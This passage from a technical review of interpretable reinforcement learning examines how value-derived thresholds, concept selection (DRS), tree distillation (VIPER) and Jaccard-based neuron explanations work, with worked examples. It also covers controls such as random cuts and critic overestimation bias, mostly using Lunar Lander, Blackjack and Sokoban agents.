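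Bewley and Lawry then applied the method to a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine controls, using 100,000 observations of a well-trained agent and equal weights. They grew the tree to 1,000 leaves and kept the 450-leaf version based on how well it predicted data not used in training. Its errors stayed higher than in the road task, especially for the derivative, but it was still detailed enough to show that the agent handled left and right differently. Because 450 rectangles in eight dimensions are too many to learn as a vocabulary, they plotted two features at a time, averaging over the others.

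In the plot of height against vertical speed, the main engine's activity changes abruptly at a vertical speed of 0 and a height of about 1. Jiang and colleagues found value-based thresholds close to both, at 0.07 for vertical speed and 0.91 for height. Their other four thresholds on these two features don't match any of the abrupt changes that Bewley and Lawry describe. The match is suggestive, but the two agents had different controls and training, and the tree's splits depended partly on value. Telling whether the agreement is more than a coincidence would require computing both kinds of threshold from the same agent's flights.

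## Can concepts be chosen for their relevance to decisions?

TripleTree places its own cuts and may need hundreds of them. Raman and colleagues instead start from a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts, called a concept bank, and look for the few that an agent needs to act well. They call a concept decision-relevant if dropping it would leave the agent unable to distinguish states that require different actions. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks these concepts. They then train a new agent that receives only the selected concepts as input, so a poor selection lowers its reward.

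### Abstraction error

A set of concepts leaves two states together if every concept in the set has the same value in both. Raman and colleagues measure the harm with the Q-distance, D(s,s′), the largest difference over all actions between the action values of the two states. The abstraction error of the set is the largest Q-distance among the pairs it leaves together:

ε = max D(s,s′), over all s and s′ with the same concept values

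If ε is small, the bound by Abel and colleagues limits how much return the agent can lose.

One of their examples is a ring of four positions. The agent can stay or move to either neighbour, and it earns 1 for every step that starts at position 1 or 3. If it may use only one concept, "the position is even" is enough for it to stay on odd positions and leave even ones. For γ = 0.9, its average return is then 9.5, the best possible. The abstraction error is 0, because positions 1 and 3 have identical action values, and so do 2 and 4.

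The concept "the position is divisible by 3" singles out only position 3. The agent has to treat the other three positions alike, so it also leaves position 1, where it should have stayed, and its average return falls to 9.1. The value of staying is 10 at position 1 but 8.1 at position 2, so the abstraction error is 1.9.

### Selecting k concepts

For each pair of states, let Y(s,s′) be 1 if the pair counts as separated and 0 if it does not. DRS minimises the total Q-distance of the pairs left together:

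Σ D(s,s′) · (1 − Y(s,s′))

The selection has to obey four rules:

- It contains at most k concepts.
- Y(s,s′) can be 1 only if a selected concept is true in one of the two states and false in the other.
- Among the pairs in which the agent takes different actions, at least a share ρ has Y = 1.
- A pair can have Y = 1 only if every pair with a larger Q-distance also has Y = 1.

DRS finds distinctions that value-based cuts miss. In the earlier example with two doors, DRS would select the concept "the light is red" because the two states have a large Q-distance.

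However, the Q-distance is also large when every action is worth more in one state than in the other. In the ten-cell corridor, where stepping right is always best, DRS would choose the threshold between cells 5 and 6 if it were allowed only one. Despite its name, DRS can therefore select a concept that makes no difference to the agent's action.

Raman and colleagues prove that, with the fourth rule in place and ρ = 0, the selected concepts have the smallest abstraction error possible with any k concepts from the bank. In their experiments, they drop the fourth rule, which they found too strict, and set ρ to 0.75. The proof does not cover that version, which minimises a total instead of the worst case.

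Any separation reduces the total, even a pointless one. Suppose the state included a coin flip that affected nothing. The concept "heads" would separate half of all pairs and so remove about half of the total. Now suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the action values all equal x. A threshold at 0.9 separates only 18 percent of the pairs and removes 27 percent of the total, so the coin would score higher. Under variance reduction, the coin would score zero.

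This weakness may explain a result on bird photographs. The researchers replaced action values with species labels and gave every pair of different species the same distance. DRS then picked the same concepts as a simple rule that prefers concepts that divide the data evenly. The researchers say the two matched because those concepts were also the best predictors of species, but an objective that rewards any separation would produce the same match.

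### Why the search is hard, and how it stays small

Finding the best k concepts is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof starts from weighted maximum coverage, which is already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, we have overlapping sets of weighted items and want the k sets that together cover the most weight.

Raman and colleagues turn each item into a choice like the one between the two doors, with two possible states. The left action earns the item's weight in one state, and the right action earns it in the other. Each set becomes a concept that distinguishes the two states for every item in the set. If the agent can distinguish an item's two states, it always earns the item's weight. Otherwise, it earns half the weight on average. The best k concepts therefore correspond to the best k sets, so a fast method for choosing concepts would also solve the coverage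 problem quickly.

Merging all states that agree on every concept in the bank makes the problems that arise in practice small enough for a standard optimisation program to solve. Pong has 228 concepts, which allow 2²²⁸ combinations, but only 1,951 of them occurred in 200,000 steps of play, leaving about 1.9 million pairs of merged states to consider. Selection took less than ten minutes in every task, and doubling Pong's bank with redundant concepts increased the time by only 23 percent.

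### Results in five tasks

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole (the pole-balancing task), MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a door), the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and the simulated diabetes patient. They used six random seeds and selected a quarter of the concepts in each bank, which is 3 of 12 in CartPole and 57 of 228 in Pong. They compared DRS with selecting concepts at random, by how evenly each concept divides the states ("variance"), or by how much each concept reduces the spread of the action values ("greedy").

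When the agents received the true concept values, DRS beat the best of these baselines by 159 percent in CartPole, 28 percent in MiniGrid, 5 percent in Boxing and 44 percent in the glucose task. These percentages compare rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so they depend on which reward is set to 0. For glucose, the researchers set the range from their own policies' results, and setting 0 at a lower reward would shrink the 44 percent. An appendix also gives a 131 percent gain for glucose with ten concepts, which seems to be the same setting.

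In Pong, DRS did poorly with true concept values but well when a neural network had to estimate the concepts from images, although we would expect estimation errors to make the task harder. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the agent receives the network's raw scores, which aren't rounded to yes or no. A score for "the ball is right of centre" may rise gradually as the ball moves right, and the agent could then learn more from it than which side of the threshold the ball is on. If so, the image-based results are weaker evidence about where good thresholds lie.

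The researchers also built a variant called DRS-log for such estimates. If a concept differs between two states and each estimate is right 85 percent of the time, the two estimates differ with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent. DRS-log accounts for this when it counts a pair of states as separated. In CartPole, both versions beat the baselines by at least 58 percent.

In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the variance and greedy baselines kept none. The direction determines what the agent has to do next, but it probably changes the expected return very little, because an agent facing the wrong way needs only a turn or two to correct itself.

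### Is this a test of value against decision?

The greedy baseline is the method most similar to value-based cutting. It scores each concept by adding the standard deviation of the action values where the concept is true to the standard deviation where it is false, then summing over all actions. It keeps the concepts with the lowest scores.

DRS usually beat this baseline, but the two methods differ in more than how they use value and action. The baseline scores each concept separately, so it can fill its budget with near-duplicates such as "speed above 0.50" and "speed above 0.51". DRS scores the selection as a whole, so a second concept that separates the same pairs adds nothing. The baseline also uses all the action values, whereas Jiang and colleagues use only the highest.

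At least as the paper's appendix describes it, its score is also weaker than variance reduction because it does not weight the two sides of a cut by their share of the states. If the values rise linearly from 0 to 1, a cut at t leaves standard deviations of t/√12 and (1 − t)/√12. These add up to 1/√12 for every t, so a cut that splits off one percent of the states scores as well as a cut in the middle. A cleaner test would keep the DRS optimisation and change only the distance between states, using differences in V in one run and Q-distance in another.

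Raman and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the method at a time. They tested ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 in CartPole and MiniGrid. With ρ = 0, the agent's choice of action affects the selection only through the action values, and performance was worse than with ρ = 0.75. This suggests that requiring the selection to separate different actions helps. Performance was also worse with ρ = 0.99, which forces the selection to separate nearly every pair with different actions, even where the choice hardly matters, much like the policy criterion in adaptive tile coding.

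The evidence is limited. The researchers describe the CartPole results as noisy and say small changes in the selected concepts can greatly affect performance. They also chose ρ = 0.75 using two of the five tasks in the main comparison, which may have favoured DRS there.

### Trees fitted to the agent's actions

DRS selects among boundaries that people have already placed, but we can also find new boundaries by fitting a decision tree to the agent's actions. We record the action the agent takes in each of many states, and the fitting algorithm searches for thresholds that separate the actions.

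A plain tree treats all disagreements with the agent as equally bad. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) show that this can be misleading. In a simplified version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A trapdoor near the left end leads to a prize of 30, and the right end holds a prize of 29.5. The agent walks left and drops through the trapdoor. A policy that always goes left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the trapdoor but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

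Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight based on what a mistake there could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Draw a sample from the records, choosing states with probability proportional to their weight.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play, add the states it reaches to the records with the action the agent would have taken, and return to step 2.

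After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. Step 4 matters because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in states the agent rarely visits.

Bastani and colleagues needed a decision tree of 769 nodes to match the agent's perfect score in Pong, using seven features to describe the game. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. In a version of CartPole, a single threshold was enough for a perfect score.

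The table compares these rules with variance reduction in three earlier examples. The DRS entries assume a budget of one concept and a bank containing every possible threshold. The tilt example also assumes that the penalty for turning the wrong way is always the same.

| Rule | Corridor, where the best action never changes | Two doors, where V never changes | Tilt, where the action flips at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
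| Variance reduction on V | cuts between cells 6 and 7 | ignores the light | never cuts at 0 |
| DRS | cuts between cells 5 and 6 | selects the light | cuts at 0 |
| Tree fitted to actions, with or without weights | makes no cut | cuts on the light | cuts at 0 |

VIPER's weight uses the worst action, but the tree may confuse the best action with a different one. In puddle world, moving up and moving right are often almost equally good. The weight in those states would still be about 2 points, because a step left or down wastes that step and another to undo it. The tree could therefore use cuts to separate up from right where the choice matters little.

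Bastani and colleagues also prove that the return a tree loses exactly equals the sum, over the states the tree itself visits, of the original agent's V(s) minus that agent's value for the action the tree chooses. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar objective for a tree that decides when an overloaded AI service should lower the quality of its answers. The objective multiplies the value lost in each state by how often that state occurs.

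A worst-case bound can be much tighter if it accounts for the loss from each disagreement instead of only the number of disagreements. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* compares the two kinds of bound in a task with a key and a door, where the loss-based bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

### Later results and other weights

The weights do not always help as much as they did in Pong. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithm with and without the weights in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The weighted version did best on Atari games described by object positions. For simpler control tasks, including Lunar Lander, they continued with the unweighted version, and their small policies almost always matched the original agent.

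Kohler and colleagues also point out that agents trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, have no Q-function from which to compute the weights. For such agents, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the agent gives each action. This measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose. For a Q-learning agent, such as the lander of Jiang and colleagues, the weights can be computed directly from its Q-function.

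Newer methods use value in other ways, some of them less suited to finding decision boundaries. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) weights each recorded action by the return that followed it. In the corridor, this would emphasise the cells near the exit, although a wrong step is only one reason their returns differ.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a simple linear policy in each. It adds regions where the critic gives the simple policy's action a low value. In Lunar Lander, this method needed about 56 regions and reached an average return of 155, while placing new regions at random needed 152 and reached 161. A low value can also mean that every action is poor, as in a state already close to a crash,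 so it does not prove that the simple policy chose badly. Subtracting the state's value, V, would isolate the effect of the action. Each state belongs to the region of its nearest reference point, so the regions have no named thresholds.

### From a tree to a vocabulary

Trees fitted to actions often have far too many thresholds for a reader. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) counts every disagreement equally when fitting trees, and gets about 1,800 thresholds per agent at a depth of 15. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, show that many thresholds may be unnecessary. They removed rarely used parts of a tree for the continuous version of Lunar Lander and checked the reward after each removal, because some of these parts turned out to be crucial. The tree shrank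 from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its average reward fell from 236 to 206, though results varied widely between flights.

A tree with 32 leaves has 31 cuts, but they do not form a shared vocabulary, because the threshold for "fast" can differ between branches. Boundaries that depend on several features at once are also a problem. If an agent fires its engine when a combination of speed and height crosses a limit, its decision boundary is a slanted line, which thresholds on single features can only approximate in steps. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that the number of rules needed can grow as B^(d−1), where B is the number of intervals per feature and d is the number of features. With ten intervals and three features, that is on the order of 100 rules.

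A small tree trained to imitate an expert may also perform worse than another tree of the same size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-lane road where one lane has no potholes but gives 10 percent less reward. An expert gets more reward by weaving between the other two lanes, which requires many thresholds. A shallow tree that imitates the weaving hits potholes, and would do better to stay in the safe lane. *SPOT* (2025) calls this an imitation gap. Topin and colleagues avoid it by training the tree directly on the task.

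That works well as a readable replacement for the agent, but it does not explain the existing agent, which still weaves. Reward alone is therefore a poor measure of how faithful an explanation is. In the discrete version of Lunar Lander, one of the trees that Ringer and Tokic fitted averaged 233 points, while the network it imitated averaged 149, so the two must have behaved differently in ways that affected the score.

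### Could value-derived cuts supply the bank?

Value-derived cuts and DRS could complement each other, though we have not tested this combination. We would first run variance reduction on each feature and turn every threshold into a concept, such as "vertical speed is above -0.48". The 18 published thresholds for Lunar Lander and the two leg contacts would give a bank of 20 concepts, from which DRS could select five, the same share as in the experiments by Raman and colleagues. We could also start with many more thresholds per feature, which would make the elbow method unnecessary.

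But DRS cannot add a boundary that the bank lacks. In the tilt example, the first three value-derived cuts are at -0.53, 0.36 and 0.62, while the action flips at 0. If all tilts are equally common, these cuts separate 81 percent of the pairs of tilts that require different actions, which satisfies ρ = 0.75 without a cut at 0. Merging states beforehand would hide the problem completely, because all tilts between -0.53 and 0.36 would count as a single state.

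The bank would therefore need cuts from other sources too. These could come from a tree fitted to the agent's actions, or from applying variance reduction to the difference between two action values instead of V. If turning the wrong way always lowers the expected return by the same amount, this difference jumps at a tilt of 0, and a cut there removes all of its variance. The lander has four actions and so six such differences, each of which could contribute thresholds.

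After selecting the thresholds, we could count, for each one, the pairs with different actions that only it separates. A threshold with a count near zero may still help a reader predict the return, but the explanation should not present it as the reason for an action.

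## Do value-derived concepts explain the agent's neurons and actions?

Jiang and colleagues use their intervals to describe individual neurons in the trained network. They check these descriptions by altering a state and observing how the neuron and the agent respond, although they did not design the intervals to predict the agent's actions. If neurons switch on and off close to the value-derived thresholds, the thresholds reflect something inside the network as well as summarising its output.

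### From intervals to formulas

The matching algorithm comes from Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, who used it on networks that classify images and pairs of sentences. For every recorded state, it notes whether the neuron is active (for the lander, whether its value is above zero) and which atomic concepts are true. It then looks for a formula that is true in the same states in which the neuron is active. The measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity:

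J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

J is 1 if the two sets of states are identical and 0 if they have no state in common. States where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false do not affect J.

Suppose we have ten recorded states and the neuron is active in states 1 to 4.

| Formula | States where it is true | Jaccard similarity |
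|---|---|---|
| low altitude | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| fast descent | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| strong tilt | 4, 9 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| low altitude and fast descent | 1, 2, 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| (low altitude and fast descent) or strong tilt | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The algorithm finds such formulas by beam search. It scores all single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each by one concept using "and", "or" or "and not", and again keeps the ten best. Jiang and colleagues stop at five concepts and report the formula with the highest score. The lander has 26 concepts if we count each leg contact as one, which allows about 650 million formulas of up to five concepts. Beam search scores fewer than 3,000 of them.

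Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search guaranteed to find the best formula for neurons in image networks. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The lander's concepts overlap, since a craft can be low and falling fast at the same time. With only 26 concepts, a computer could try all 650 million formulas. That would be worthwhile before comparing two sets of thresholds, because otherwise one set might score higher only because beam search came closer to the best formulas for it.

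### High scores and common states

Jiang and colleagues report high scores for some of the lander's neurons: 0.984 for neuron 19, which they describe as detecting a landing, 0.999 for neuron 41, which they link to controlling the craft's tilt, and 0.840 for neuron 9. Mu and Andreas got much lower scores for image neurons, averaging 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten.

Much of that difference could come from how often the neurons are active. Mu and Andreas set the threshold for each image neuron so that the neuron was active at only 0.5 percent of image positions, and it is hard to find a formula that matches such rare activity. A neuron that is active nearly everywhere is easy to match, because any formula that is true nearly everywhere will overlap with it closely.

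The lander's four height intervals cover the whole range, so joining them with "or" gives a formula that is true in every state, wherever the thresholds are. Its Jaccard similarity with a neuron equals the share of states in which the neuron is active. The last column of the table gives the expected score of a formula that is unrelated to the neuron but true equally often.

| Share of states in which the neuron is active | Score of a formula that is always true | Score of an unrelated formula |
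|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Neuron 41 may be one of these cases. If it is active in 99.9 percent of states, an empty formula also scores 0.999. The score is also suspicious because a neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it usually switches along a slanted surface that depends on several features. Five intervals with fixed edges would have to follow that surface almost perfectly to score 0.999, unless hardly any states lie on the far side. Jiang and colleagues exclude neurons that are rarely active, but have no similar rule for those that are almost always active.

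Their Blackjack results show how much this can matter, because we can estimate how often each formula is true in that game. The table gives the formulas and scores for five neurons. The last column is my estimate of the score a neuron active in every hand would get with the same formula. The estimate covers only the hands first dealt and assumes an endless deck, so including hands after further draws would change it somewhat.

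| Neuron | Formula | Jaccard similarity | Score of a neuron that is always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 13 | player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 6 | player's total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 60 | total of 20 without a usable ace, or 21, against a dealer's 10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Neurons 17 and 6 have the same score, but only neuron 17's score is good evidence that its formula explains it. Few hands add up to 9, 10 or 11, so a neuron that was active in every hand would match neuron 6's formula almost as well. Neuron 60 has the lowest score in the table, 0.60, but this is still a substantial match because its formula is rarely true.

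Mu and Andreas found a similar case earlier. One of their sentence neurons, unit 473, scored 0.586 with a formula that requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to lack the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Almost any pair of sentences fits that formula, and they labelled the neuron "unclear". Three neurons they show beside it have recognisable meanings but scored only between 0.118 and 0.239.

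A simple correction is to compute (J − p)/(1 − p), where p is the share of states in which the neuron is active. The corrected score is 0 for a formula that does no better than one that is always true, and 1 for a perfect match. For neuron 41, it would be 0.998 if the neuron were active in half of all states and 0 if it were active in 99.9 percent of them.

### Does the Jaccard score pass a sanity check?

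*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. Both of its tests start with a correct description. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the cases where the concept is true, making the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random cases until the concept is true twice as often, making the description too broad. A usable measure's score should fall in both tests.

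Jaccard similarity was one of only five measures that passed. But the extra-labels test cannot cover neurons like the ones that cause problems here, because it is impossible to double the cases of a concept that is already true more than half the time. The most active simulated neurons in the study were active in 49.9 percent of inputs.

If a neuron is active in 10 percent of states and a formula matches it perfectly, extending the formula to cover twice as many states halves its score, from 1 to 0.5. If the neuron is active in 99.9 percent of states, a formula that is always true still scores 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues count only drops greater than 0.001, so they would not count this drop of 0.001.

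They stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. They also took neurons whose correct description they knew and checked whether each measure ranked that description above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.81 for Jaccard similarity. Correlation also suits the lander better, because an unrelated formula has an expected correlation of zero no matter how often the formula is true. Correlation can also use the neuron's actual value, while the Jaccard score uses only whether the neuron is "on" or "off". This matters for a neuron that is nearly always on, because only the strength of its activity is left to explain.

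### Moving the lander and changing the cards

Jiang and colleagues also tested some formulas by changing a state so that the formula no longer held. The Blackjack example shows how this test works, but it provides no evidence about value-derived thresholds because Blackjack needed none.

| Neuron | Change | Neuron's value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (total 17 to 21) | player's total from 20 to 14 | 2.04 to -1.03 | stick to hit |
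| 13 (total 6 to 10) | player's total from 6 to 17 | 2.04 to -6.89 | hit to stick |
| 17 (dealer shows 7 to 10) | dealer's card from 9 to 5 | 1.07 to -0.92 | hit to stick |

In all three cases, the neuron switched off and the action changed, but this does not show that the action changes at the edge of the concept. Neuron 13's formula ends at 10, so the closest test would change the total from 10 to 11. The neuron should then switch off, but a sensible player would still take a card, since no card can take the total above 21. The actual test changed the total from 6 to 17, and the agent chose to stick because 17 is a high total. That jump passed both the point where the neuron should switch off and the point where the action changes.

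The edges of that formula may reflect the limit on formula length rather than the neuron's behavior. A formula can contain at most five concepts, and the ranges from 6 to 10 and from 17 to 21 each use all five. If a neuron were active for every total from 4 to 10, a formula built with "or" could cover only five of those seven totals.

The lander test has the same weakness. When the researchers moved the craft from a horizontal position of 0.27 to -0.24, neuron 5 switched off and the agent changed engines. That move is longer than the width of the landing pad (0.51 versus 0.4), and it crosses all three value-derived thresholds for horizontal position (0.23, 0.12 and -0.02). The result shows that the neuron and the action depend on which side of the pad the lander is on, but a threshold anywhere between the two positions would have given the same result.

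The published values give a rough estimate of where the neuron switches. Its value fell from 4.00 to -4.48, so if the change was linear, it crossed zero at a position of about 0.03, much closer to the threshold at -0.02 than to the one at 0.23. But the change may not have been linear, because the slope of a neuron's response in a deep network can change several times between two positions.

A sharper test would move the craft just across a threshold, for example from 0.24 to 0.22, and change nothing else. We would repeat this for many recorded states close to the threshold, count how often the neuron or the action switches, and compare that with the count for equal-sized steps that cross no threshold, such as from 0.18 to 0.16. If switches are no more common at the threshold, it has no special role in the network. We could also slide the craft through the whole range in each state and record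 where the switches occur. The network is small, so this would take little computing time.

Such a test could catch a wrong prediction from the hand-set formula in the first version of the paper. In this experiment, that formula is false when the lander is between -0.25 and 0 and true on either side. The lander ended up at -0.24, so under the formula, moving it another 0.02 to the left should switch the neuron back on. But the neuron's value was -4.48, and a step that small is very unlikely to bring it above zero. The formula can still have a high Jaccard score if the agent rarely flies in that region.

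Even a switch exactly at the threshold would not show what the neuron contributes to the decision, because moving the lander changes the input to every neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between explaining what activates a neuron and explaining how the neuron affects the output. The formulas explain what activates a neuron. To explain its effect on the output, Jiang and colleagues look at the weights that connect it to the action values. In the Blackjack hand with a total of 20, neuron 28 adds 2.04 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44, to the advantage of sticking. Whether the agent would hit without that 0.44 depends on the action gap in that hand. We could test this by setting the neuron to zero and keeping the cards the same.

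### Would other cuts do as well?

High scores cannot show that value-derived thresholds are well placed unless other thresholds score lower. Jiang and colleagues do not compare their thresholds with equal intervals, quantiles or random cuts, and there are reasons to think these could score nearly as well.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth x, with x spread evenly between -1 and 1. A single neuron that outputs x when x is above 0, and 0 otherwise, is enough to compute the value. The value's slope changes at 0, where this neuron becomes active. But variance reduction does not place boundaries by slope, so with four intervals it cuts at 0.13, 0.37 and 0.68. The best formula those intervals allow for when the neuron is active is "x is above 0.13".

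| Cuts on x | Best Jaccard similarity with the neuron |
|---|---|
| value-derived: 0.13, 0.37, 0.68 | 0.87 |
| equal intervals: -0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| three random cuts | 0.80 on average |
| no cuts | 0.50 |

The equal intervals score best by luck, because one of their cuts falls on the switching point. If the neuron switched at 0.25 instead, they would score 0.75. With three random cuts, one is often fairly close to the switching point, so a score of 0.8 is weak evidence of how the thresholds were chosen.

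Researchers who study language models also make this kind of comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, each of which should have one meaning. The researchers trained versions in which a key part kept its random starting values or stayed close to them. These versions scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained tool. On a test of making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained tool scored 0.72.

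Korznikov and colleagues also tested the tool on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, the tool explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs they tried found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Value-derived intervals could also explain much of the variance while missing most of the true features, since the procedure that produces them also favors explained variance.

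*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomises the language model instead of the tool. Features from a model with random weights can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those of features from a trained model.

Both controls would be easy to run on the lander. Random cuts on the trained network would test the thresholds. We would draw several hundred sets with three cuts per feature, rerun the search for each, and count how many match the value-derived set. Value-derived cuts on an untrained network of the same shape would test whether a high score depends on learning. Both controls should be scored on flights that the search did not use, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, and the scores should allow for how often each neuron is active. Since the thresholds can change from one sample of flights to another, we would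 also need to repeat the comparison on resampled flights.

### Concepts about what comes next

Some concepts cannot be defined by any set of cuts, because they concern the agent's future behaviour rather than the size of a measurement. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found two such concepts in an agent that plays Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, if it ever does. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Two squares that look the same now can differ in both, depending on the layout of the whole board.

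Bush and colleagues let the agent play thousands of episodes and labelled every square according to what happened later. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the visible board. The probes trained on the network's activity predicted the labels far better, so their accuracy did not come only from what a linear probe can extract from the board.

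The researchers also changed the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then, without changing the board, added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random patterns of similar strength. The evidence for the first layer is weaker, because the box intervention worked only 56.2 percent of the time there, compared with 31.5 percent for random patterns.

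*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) studied a similar Sokoban agent and found that its planned moves could be read without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. The paper identified 59 that mark where the agent or a box will move, many of them specific to one direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the 59, which lowered it by 41.3 percent.

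Unlike the lander study, these studies include as controls a baseline without access to the network, random interventions, and groups of equal size. They do not show that a small lander network contains plans, because the Sokoban agents have a memory and run several rounds of computation before each move, whereas the lander's network computes its action values from the current state in a single pass.

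We could also label the lander's recorded states, for example by whether the craft touched the ground within the next second. At a constant speed of descent, the time to the ground is the height divided by that speed, so a threshold on either feature alone can't express it. If this label matched a neuron on new flights better than any formula of intervals did, it would give us a name for the neuron that we couldn't have found by dividing each feature into intervals, however many we used.

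## Does the explanation inherit the agent's mistakes?

Value-derived concepts get their boundaries from the critic, so mistakes in the critic's estimates can carry over into the concepts. An engineer looking for a bug may need to see those mistakes, but they will mislead someone who wants to know how fast a craft can safely descend.

### Three value functions

"The value of a state" can mean three different quantities:

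- the critic's estimate, which is the number the trained network produces
- the true value of the agent's policy, which is the average return the agent would get if we ran it from that state many times
- the value of the best policy, which is the average return an ideal agent would get

Suppose a craft approaches the ground at a speed between 0 and 1, with all speeds equally common. A safe landing is worth 10 and a crash is worth 0. The agent lands safely at speeds below 0.5 and crashes at higher speeds. Its critic's value estimate drops at a speed of 0.7. An ideal pilot could land safely at speeds below 0.8.

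| Speed | Critic's estimate | True value of the agent's policy | Value of the best policy | Label from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | "safe" |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 | "safe" |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | "dangerous" |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "dangerous" |

Variance reduction on the critic's estimates puts the cut at a speed of 0.7, and we might call the two intervals "safe" and "dangerous". But two-sevenths of the "safe" speeds end in a crash. The reconstruction error does not reveal this, because it is computed from the same wrong estimates and is therefore zero. The cut removes only 43 percent of the variance in the agent's true values.

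The labels also give little information about what is possible in the task. Speeds of 0.6 and 0.75 are both dangerous for this agent and safe for the ideal pilot, but 0.6 is labeled "safe" and 0.75 is labeled "dangerous".

### Estimates that are too high

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimated action value in the next state. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose all four of the lander's actions are truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages about 5.1. Q-learning then carries this error into its estimates for earlier states.

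*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) shows that adding random noise to the values used in each update made Q-learning settle on values above the optimal ones. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate limits on how fast positive and negative errors shrink, and the limit for positive errors is weaker. Lee calls this indirect evidence because a difference between two upper limits need not appear in every run.

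Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed in 2016 that DQN can substantially overestimate values on Atari games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that this removes only part of the bias. Raman and colleagues use the Double DQN rule to estimate the action values for their concept selection. Jiang and colleagues describe their lander simply as a DQN agent and place their cuts using its highest action value, which this bias can inflate.

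Overestimating every state by the same amount would not move any threshold, because adding a constant leaves all variances unchanged. But the bias is usually uneven. With two actions and the same random errors as before, the bias is 2.8 points if the actions are equally good, but only about 0.04 points if one is better by 15 points. The critic's estimates may therefore have a small bump near a decision boundary, where the best actions are almost tied, even if the true value does not.

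### Critics that miss the shape of the value function

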